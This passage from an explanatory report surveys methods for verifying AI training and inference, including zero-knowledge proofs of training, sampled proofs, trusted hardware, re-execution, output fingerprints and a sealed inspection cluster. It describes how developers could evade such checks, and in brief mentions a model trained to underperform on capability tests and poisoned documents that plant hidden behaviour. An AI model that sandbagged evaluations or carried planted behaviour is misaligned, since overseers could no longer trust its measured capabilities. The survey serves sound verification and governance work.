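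### Certifying the outcome instead

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the training run out of the proof altogether. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system produces an outcome certificate, for the loss or some other score on the auditor's texts. The proof contains no gradients or updates.

For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They benchmarked the main operations separately, so a complete proof would take somewhat longer. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU, however long the developer had trained the model.

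An auditor can learn a little about a model's training history this way. The developer can also commit to an earlier version and prove that the new one does better on the auditor's texts, which is evidence of some useful training between the two. The auditor can also ask for the loss on a single text, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised it. But Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a model trained on a particular record. For example, a famous speech will have a low loss because many other documents quote it.

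Two developers could end up with identical weights, one after using $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the other after a wasteful $5 \times 10^{25}$. Their outcome certificates would be the same, although only the first stayed below the EU threshold.

| Question about a declared model | Proof of training | Outcome certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reach a required test score? | No | Yes |
| How much computing did its training run use? | Yes | No |
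| Is a certain document missing from the committed data? | Yes, for exact copies | No |
| Did the developer apply differential privacy? | Yes | No |
| Did the developer start from another company's model? | Yes, if the proof goes back to random weights | No |
| Did training include a banned method, such as reinforcement learning? | Yes | No |

Legislators could greatly reduce the amount of proving required by replacing compute thresholds with capability tests, but the rule would be easier to evade. A developer can train a model to do badly on a capability test, whereas it cannot reduce the computing that a finished run has already used.

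### A hundred-day run at fine-tuning rates

VeriLoRA's developers put its overhead at about 1,000 times an ordinary fine-tuning step. At that rate, proving a training run of 100 days on the same hardware would take

$$100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 274 \text{ years}.$$

Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 5,000 to 11,100 times for the same program. At that rate, the proof would take roughly 1,400 to 3,000 years. Baker and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 500,000 times for proofs of training, which would raise the time to 137,000 years.

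A developer could finish sooner than these figures suggest by storing the weights after every training step and proving the steps in parallel. With 1,000 times as many GPUs, it could complete the 274 years of work in 100 days. For a training run that cost $100 million, the proof would cost around $100 billion.

Nobody has measured the overhead of proving a large language model's pretraining, the long initial training run from random weights. An estimate that uses a ratio from fine-tuning assumes the same ratio holds for pretraining, and it could be too high or too low.

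Pretraining changes all the weights, so the prover needs a new commitment to them at every step, but this adds relatively little computation. FlashProve took 39 minutes on one GPU to commit to 400 billion weights. Doing this 100,000 times would take 65,000 GPU-hours, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model that size takes around 10 million. Even with ten times as many steps and three numbers for each weight, the commitments would take only about a fifth as many GPU-hours as the training. A frontier run processes millions of tokens per step, so most of the proving work comes from the intermediate values and gradients, which grow with the number of tokens, rather than from the weights.

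The real ratio could be worse because Xia and colleagues compared VeriLoRA with ordinary 16-bit software on a single GPU. Frontier developers tune their software heavily and split each model across thousands of GPUs, and existing proofs of training do not cover the exchange of data between those GPUs.

The best proofs of inference take about 90 times as much computation as the inference itself. If proofs of training could match that, proving the 100-day run would take about 25 years on the same hardware, or 100 days on 90 times as many GPUs. No published system comes close to this for training, and even if one did, few developers would pay 90 times the cost of training for a proof.

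### Committing during the run and proving parts of it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed in June 2026 to avoid these costs by having the developer prove only parts of a run. The developer records fingerprints of the whole run as it happens, and an auditor later chooses which parts must be proved.

Before training starts, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification. The specification is machine-readable and lists the layers, the number formats, the exact order of additions and the seed for the data order. During the run, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step and link the hashes into a chain. An auditor's device on the cables between the machines independently hashes the traffic. Without this device, the developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place.

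The auditor also commits to a secret seed before the run and reveals it only once the record is complete. The seed determines which steps, layers and table entries to check. The developer then repeats the chosen calculations on its own GPUs and feeds the results to a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", which can prove that any given program ran correctly. In this case, the program checks that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that the declared operations connect those numbers.

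This design would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so the developer would not have to train an integer model. The program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses about 90 equations to check the rounding of each multiplication and addition. The random-vector shortcut for matrix products does not work because the two sides of the check add numbers in different orders and round differently. The program instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$, but a developer that altered only a handful would probably go undetected. Yoon and colleagues' estimate for a much smaller model suggests that checking every entry would be far too slow.

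The auditor sees only a hash of the specification. A public program checks the specification without revealing it and rejects any operation not on a fixed list of standard ones, such as matrix products, attention and common optimisers. This should rule out a worthless specification that just copies finished weights from a data file. The length of the hash chain would still reveal the number of layers.

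A developer could also make promises at the start that every later proof has to respect. For a compute limit, each proof of a step includes a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}.$$

Once the total reached the limit, the developer could not make a valid proof for another step. The auditor's device counts the exchanges between machines, so it would reveal any steps the developer left out of the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce only a compute threshold would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The developer could also promise not to use reinforcement learning, or to limit the share of the data that a public classifier flags as harmful. These checks apply to a declared run on machines the auditor can monitor, so they do not reveal a secret run elsewhere.

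The basic design fixes the starting weights but does not prove that they were random, so a developer could evade a compute limit by starting from a model that it had nearly finished on unmonitored machines. The paper mentions an upgrade that would prove where the starting weights came from, but describes it as not ready.

### What the single-digit estimate leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, on a budget of $100 million. They think a working proof of concept could be ready for deployment in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

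| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that still needs tuning |
| Storing the last 100 versions of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the parts that the auditor picks | About 0.3% | Estimate, outside the training-side figure |
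| Repeatable arithmetic when GPUs share a layer | Possibly 6–10% | Estimate, not in the total |

The only measured figure in the table comes from a small model on eight GPUs. The slowdown rose with the length of the text, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192. When several GPUs share the work of a single layer, as they usually do in frontier training, existing ways of making their sums repeatable reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that custom software, not yet written, will remove most of this loss.

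The developer can keep storage small only if the auditor quickly chooses which training steps to check. Each version of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing the last 100 takes 81 terabytes. To be able to prove any step of a 100,000-step run, the developer would have to store 81 petabytes or recreate the missing versions by rerunning the training from saved checkpoints.

Another problem is that chips occasionally make errors without reporting them, and a run of this size would contain perhaps 100 to 1,000 of these errors. An honest developer could fail a check because of one, and a dishonest developer could blame a deliberate change on one. Nobody yet has a reliable test to tell such an error from a deliberate change.

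The estimate also applies only to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would need to be extended to cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres. This restriction is serious because many leading models are mixtures of experts and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The paper argues that pretraining has to come first because every later version of a model builds on it. That is reasonable, but a compute limit that ignored reinforcement learning would miss a growing part of total compute.

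Nobody has built the complete system. The proposal lists 13 open problems, including the lack of a standard way to match network traffic to the numbers inside the GPUs. The riskiest is proving a backward pass in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a transformer with a million weights. zkDL and Kaizen proved backward passes for larger networks, but in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle to the floating-point proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

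They describe their overhead of 2 to 10 percent as roughly five orders of magnitude below Baker and colleagues' estimate of 500,000, but the two figures measure different things. Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of proving the training, whereas the 2 to 10 percent comes mostly from keeping records that would allow the developer to prove any part of the training later.

Under the paper's own assumptions, proving one full step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost $14,000, even with only a sample of entries checked. The proposed audit includes just ten such proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, for a total of $326,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. That would still be a big improvement on a thousandfold overhead, if the assumptions hold, but the single-digit figure depends on leaving nearly all of the run unproved.

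## Proving a sample, and checking without zero-knowledge proofs

If a developer can't predict which parts of its work it will have to prove, it risks being caught wherever it cheats, even if most of the work is never proved. How much cheating would go undetected depends on the size of the sample.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose a developer has broken the rules in a fraction $f$ of its work, and a checker picks $k$ pieces at random. If checking a bad piece always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

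$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

As with the auditor's 300 photographs, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a deviation in 1 percent of the work. The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so 300 checks do as well for a billion replies as for a million. For a deviation in a fraction $f$ of the work, a 95 percent chance of catching it takes about $3/f$ checks.

Proving only a sample of requests makes a large overhead tolerable for inference. FlashProve's proofs take at least 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, so proving one request in 1,000 adds at least 7 percent. A service that proved 300 of its hundred million daily requests would add at least 0.02 percent.

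In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, an undated working draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya estimates how many replies could be proved in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. He assumes zkLLM's 2024 speed, at which 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, could make about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs pass, the checker can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the replies broke the rules. That limit still allows nearly five million rule-breaking replies a day.

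Sampling helps less with training, because a run has far fewer steps than a service has requests. At the thousandfold overhead that VeriLoRA reports for a fine-tuning step, proving 300 steps out of 100,000 would take three times as much compute as the whole run. Proving smaller pieces would reduce this. If each step processes 1,000 separate texts, the developer could prove the gradients for 300 texts out of 100 million, using about 0.3 percent of the run's compute. It would also have to show that the gradients for all the texts add up to the update it applied.

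### Rules that tolerate sampling

If a developer alters only one of a million steps, checking 300 of them at random has a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. The checker would have to examine 950,000 steps to have a 95 percent chance.

One step can matter a great deal in training. A developer could replace all the weights at step 500,000 with those of a different model, and every later step would still follow correctly from the one before. Measuring how far the weights moved at each step takes little compute and would expose a crude swap. The developer could spread the change over many steps to pass that test, but a random sample would then be more likely to include one of the altered steps.

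Sampling suits rules that a developer can profitably break only on a large scale. Serving a cheaper model saves little money unless many customers get it. A developer that far exceeds a compute limit has to misreport a large part of the run to hide it. Sampling also suits a rule that no source may supply more than 5 percent of the training data, provided that the breach is substantial.

Other rules can be broken by a single item, which a sample can easily miss. One reply may be enough to help somebody build a weapon, and a few poisoned documents may plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Sampling also cannot show that a dataset excludes a certain book or that a developer removed one patient's records. A borrower who doubts a lender's decision could demand a proof of her own case, since a sample would probably leave it out. This works only when somebody has a reason to complain, and a user who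 receives forbidden instructions has none.

Even a small chance of detection can deter cheating. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography, meaning a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party stays honest when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. A 5 percent chance of detection each month compounds to 46 percent over a year.

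As with any audit, the developer must commit to a complete set of records before anyone draws the sample. A refusal to answer must also count as a failure.

The developer must not control the draw either. In a proof without back-and-forth, the developer can change something trivial in its messages to get a new draw. If cheating has a 5 percent chance of escaping 300 checks, the developer would need about 20 tries on average to get a draw that misses it.

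Hardware faults are another limit, because they can make honest work fail a check. They also complicate audits of training. If one honest piece in a thousand fails its check, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya proposes that rival states agree in advance on how to investigate such alarms, but he doesn't specify the procedure.

### Checking random paths through a network

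A checker can sample within a single reply as well as between replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very light version. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and, for each reply, to every intermediate value in the network. The checker picks a random output value and asks for the values that fed into it and the committed weights that connect them. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 1, the output should be 11 before any further function is applied. The checker then picks one of those inputs and repeats the test, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

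Checking scattered values would be less effective than checking a path. In the team's experiments, wrong models were detectable mostly in the later layers, so they would often pass a random check in an early layer. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

The team tested the method on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, they replaced a network trained to tell dogs from cats with one trained to tell dogs from squirrels. Every path differed between the two networks, even though both were given images of dogs. The team also tried to forge intermediate values that would make a wrong output look right. No attempt succeeded over millions of paths, although they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

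This is good evidence that a provider has not swapped in a substantially different model, but much weaker evidence that it has not tampered with the right one. If the provider alters a single value in a layer of 4,096 values, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it, and the checker would need about 12,000 paths for 95 percent confidence. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

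In exchange, the provider can produce each proof in milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the method is not zero-knowledge, because it reveals all the weights leading into every value on the path. Repeated checks would gradually expose the model. The method suits open models, and perhaps auditors whom the developer already trusts with parts of the weights. The team suggests adding zero knowledge later, with some overhead.

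### FlashProve-Next and its tolerances

*FlashProve-Next*, a November 2026 preprint by independent researcher Liang Song, combines sampling with secrecy. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model while software records the intermediate values. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves a random selection of operations and token choices. Each sampled operation must match a reference calculation within a margin for rounding. Each reference calculation starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer and the provider doesn't need an integer model.

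Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and its proofs would still pass. Song argues that the common ways to save money would corrupt more of the computation than this. For example, routing a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of its computation wrong.

These defaults require 315 checks because a provider could make repeated attempts to escape detection. Each check halves the chance that a provider at the threshold succeeds. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants to keep the total chance of success below $2^{-40}$, so a single attempt may have at most a $2^{-104}$ chance. That takes 104 checks, plus one to leave room for other errors, in each of three groups: the processing of the prompt, the computation of the reply and the choice of tokens. If an outsider supplies the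 random seed after the provider has committed, 153 checks are enough for a weaker guarantee. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work.

A provider could skip some computation and stay within the rounding margin. With a text of 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which earlier tokens mattered least could skip attention work that makes up 52 to 55 percent of all the computation. Recording one more number for each attention calculation would reduce this to between 33 and 37 percent. These figures are upper limits, because no real provider would have such perfect knowledge.

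Honest providers can also fail the check if they use the wrong settings. With the default options of PyTorch, a standard AI software library, three quarters of the tested results for two types of operation fell outside the margin. Changing the settings slowed the service by less than 3 percent, and millions of checked operations on several models then produced no false alarms.

So far, these proofs are still slow, even with sampling. An early version took about 1,009 times as long as generating the reply for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A later one took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generation. FlashProve took 59 seconds for one request to a model with 400 billion weights, but it ran on different hardware and proved a less complete statement. *FlashProve-Next* proves much more about each sampled operation, and its relation covers hidden prompts and random token choices.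 Its overhead is measured against a service that handles one request at a time, and would be higher against a busy commercial server.

Song proposes to sample again and prove at most 1 percent of replies, which would still roughly double the computing the service needs. The mathematical argument that the faster version hides everything it should is also incomplete.

### Trusted hardware

If a developer and a checker both trust a chip's maker, they can avoid most of this overhead by using a trusted execution environment, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner and signs a report of what code ran. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements in which this feature reduced an H100 GPU's output by 2.9 percent when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one.

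The environment can also run the auditor's questions on the model without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the model's developer. The auditor can therefore reuse its questions, unlike with a zero-knowledge proof. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted this arrangement with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. It is probably the most practical option for evaluations within one country or between friendly countries.

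The signed report can be trusted only as far as the chip that produces it. Someone who extracts the signing key can forge reports, and the machine's owner can attack it physically or infer secrets from its timing and power use. Two companies may accept these risks, but rival states have less reason to, because a chip maker may be unable to resist its own government. Cankaya cites research in which altering the chemical treatment of the silicon planted a flaw in a chip without changing its visible layout. Electron microscopes could hardly detect the flaw. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

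### Running the work again

The simplest check is re-execution, in which somebody repeats a piece of the work and compares the results. This takes about as much computation as the original piece, or less for inference, since a model can process a finished reply in one pass. *DiFR* puts such a pass at three to five times the speed of generation.

Checking a computation by repeating it is difficult because different machines can produce results that differ in the last digits, even when nobody cheats. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addresses this problem for training. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records the direction of rounding in close cases. An auditor with a different GPU repeats the training using the recorded directions, so both end up with identical weights. The method reproduced training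 exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for models of up to 117 million weights.

For inference, Cankaya proposes that the developer record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A checker can then imitate the original order of additions, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a model of four billion weights, but his program is not yet optimised for speed.

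Repeating the work requires the weights, the prompts and, for training, the data. A regulator that already holds a developer's model in secure storage could do this now. Otherwise, the developer has to trust someone else with this confidential material.

### Letting two servers argue

A customer with little computing power can ask two servers for the same result and investigate only if they disagree. Suppose each server has recorded a million intermediate states. The customer, acting as referee, asks both for a fingerprint of state 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the error is in the second half of the computation; otherwise, it is in the first. Halving the range about 20 times finds a state on which the servers agree, followed by one on which they disagree. The referee then repeats that single step to see which server is right. Anchuri and colleagues adapt this old idea to neural networks.

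The method requires at least one of the two servers to be honest, and the same arithmetic must give the same answer on both. To get matching answers, the Verde system makes GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the fixed order slows inference by 58 to 98 percent on a single GPU, and running everything twice also doubles the baseline computation.

Refereed disputes therefore work for open models that many companies host, but not for a closed model that only its developer can run, since a second server owned by the same developer would hardly be independent.

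### Fingerprints of ordinary inference

TOPLOC and *DiFR* save the provider nearly all the extra work. TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, packs the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the claimed model over the finished text and compares its own values with the fingerprint. The comparison allows for small differences, so the provider can use ordinary floating-point software.

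This check shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the real model over that reply to get a perfect fingerprint. *DiFR* argues that this would save nothing, because the provider still has to run the real model. But if the real model reads text three to five times faster than it generates it, the provider could save considerably.

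A second method in *DiFR* checks the choice of tokens without a fingerprint. Many services pick each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise. Say two tokens score 5.0 and 4.8 and receive noise of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so an honest service picks the second token. If the provider's reply contains the first, the gap of 0.3 counts as evidence against the provider. Rounding can cause occasional small gaps, but not large or frequent ones.

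In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Given 300 tokens of output, the test could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to 4 bits. An alternative that compares a few random combinations of the model's internal values needed only two tokens and used up to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Subtler changes were harder to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model, the basic token test could not distinguish a slightly higher randomness setting from the normal variation between two kinds of GPU.

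These methods are already practical for open models. A customer can download the model, send a hosting company some queries with the randomness switched off, and compare the replies with those from her own copy. With a closed model, she cannot make this comparison, because she has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions in the prompt.

### Statistical tests of training data

Training also leaves statistical traces. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check based on the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just processed. The developer hands over its training data in order, and copies of the weights from several points in the run. If the developer used a batch between two of those points, the model's loss on that batch should have fallen more than its loss on other text. This pattern will be missing for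 data the developer claims to have used but skipped.

Computing the losses for a sample of texts takes very little compute compared with training. But the test is better at finding large omissions than small additions, because a handful of secret documents hardly affects the average loss. The checker also has to see the weights and the data. A developer that refuses to share them could compute the losses itself and prove them in zero knowledge, which requires only proofs of inference, not of a backward pass.

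### A sealed cluster inside the data centre

Cankaya tries to keep the low overhead of re-execution without revealing the developer's secrets to anyone. His design is meant for rival states that don't trust each other or each other's chips, and it starts from network taps, one of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe.

The taps sit on the cables that lead into and out of a group of AI servers and hash everything that passes. The other state receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original traffic. Later, the other state picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching traffic into a small cluster in its own data centre, connected to the outside world only by a few controlled links. The cluster contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats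 the declared computation and tests whether it broke a rule. The cluster releases a short verdict only if the computers agree.

The rest of the design keeps either side from using the equipment to cheat. The developer worries that a foreign tap might smuggle out secrets, so a glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the developer recomputes the hashes. The developer also relays the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the foreign device, which checks that the developer changed nothing. Inspectors can examine a glass splitter under a microscope, which is much easier than examining a chip.

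The GPUs that repeat the work don't have to be trusted either. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised GPU can't just return the answer the developer hopes for.

The parties can answer more kinds of question with this system than with a fixed proof. An AI inspector in the sealed cluster could read the sampled replies for signs of forbidden use. If someone later invents a better test, the parties can apply it to any old records the developer has kept, so a cheat would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

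Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has built the complete system. Guards would have to watch the site permanently, and the servers must have no way to bypass the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Leaks from the sealed cluster are a greater danger, since its computers handle weights and customers' data. Even deliberate malfunctions could leak one bit each, so the parties would need to limit the number of unexplained faults. Training is also harder to monitor than inference, because the traffic between GPUs is too heavy for the simplest taps.

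Zero-knowledge proofs are his "tentative plan B". They would replace the sealed cluster, since the developer could prove facts about the tapped traffic without giving it to any foreign computer. The taps would still be needed to connect the records to a real machine.

### When nothing else will do

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker needs | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve on every request | At least 72 times prompt processing | The commitment, the text and the proof | The cryptography and the verifying program |
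| FlashProve on one request in 1,000 | About 7 percent | The same, for the sample | The same, plus a fair random draw |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Milliseconds per proof | Some weights and intermediate values | The same, plus the test's experimental record |
| Trusted execution environment | About 3–15 percent | A signed report | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Re-execution | At most about one run of each sampled piece | Weights, inputs and settings | The checker, to keep secrets |
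| Refereed dispute | At least one more full run | A second server that holds the model | At least one of the two servers |
| TOPLOC or DiFR | One pass over each sampled reply | Weights, prompts and sometimes the seed | The checker, to keep secrets |
| Statistical tests of training data | A few passes over sampled data | Data and several copies of the weights | The checker, to keep secrets |
| Taps and a sealed cluster | Target below 10 percent of hardware cost | Hashes and short verdicts | One's own computer, and a guarded site |

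Of these methods, only a zero-knowledge proof works when the weights are secret, the checker has no inside access, and there is no device or site that both sides trust. This is the position of a customer of a closed model, a small country that no developer would invite into its data centres, or a state whose rival refuses all inspections but will publish commitments. Each can check a proof on its own computer, and a court could check the same proof years later.

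A state would still need taps or inspectors to learn what is running in a rival's data centres, and a rival that has admitted those may also accept a sealed cluster. Proofs would still be useful if the rival allowed the taps but refused to let foreign computers process its secrets. The developer would then have to either prove floating-point computations exactly as its chips performed them, which Cankaya considers an open problem, or run its whole service on an integer model.
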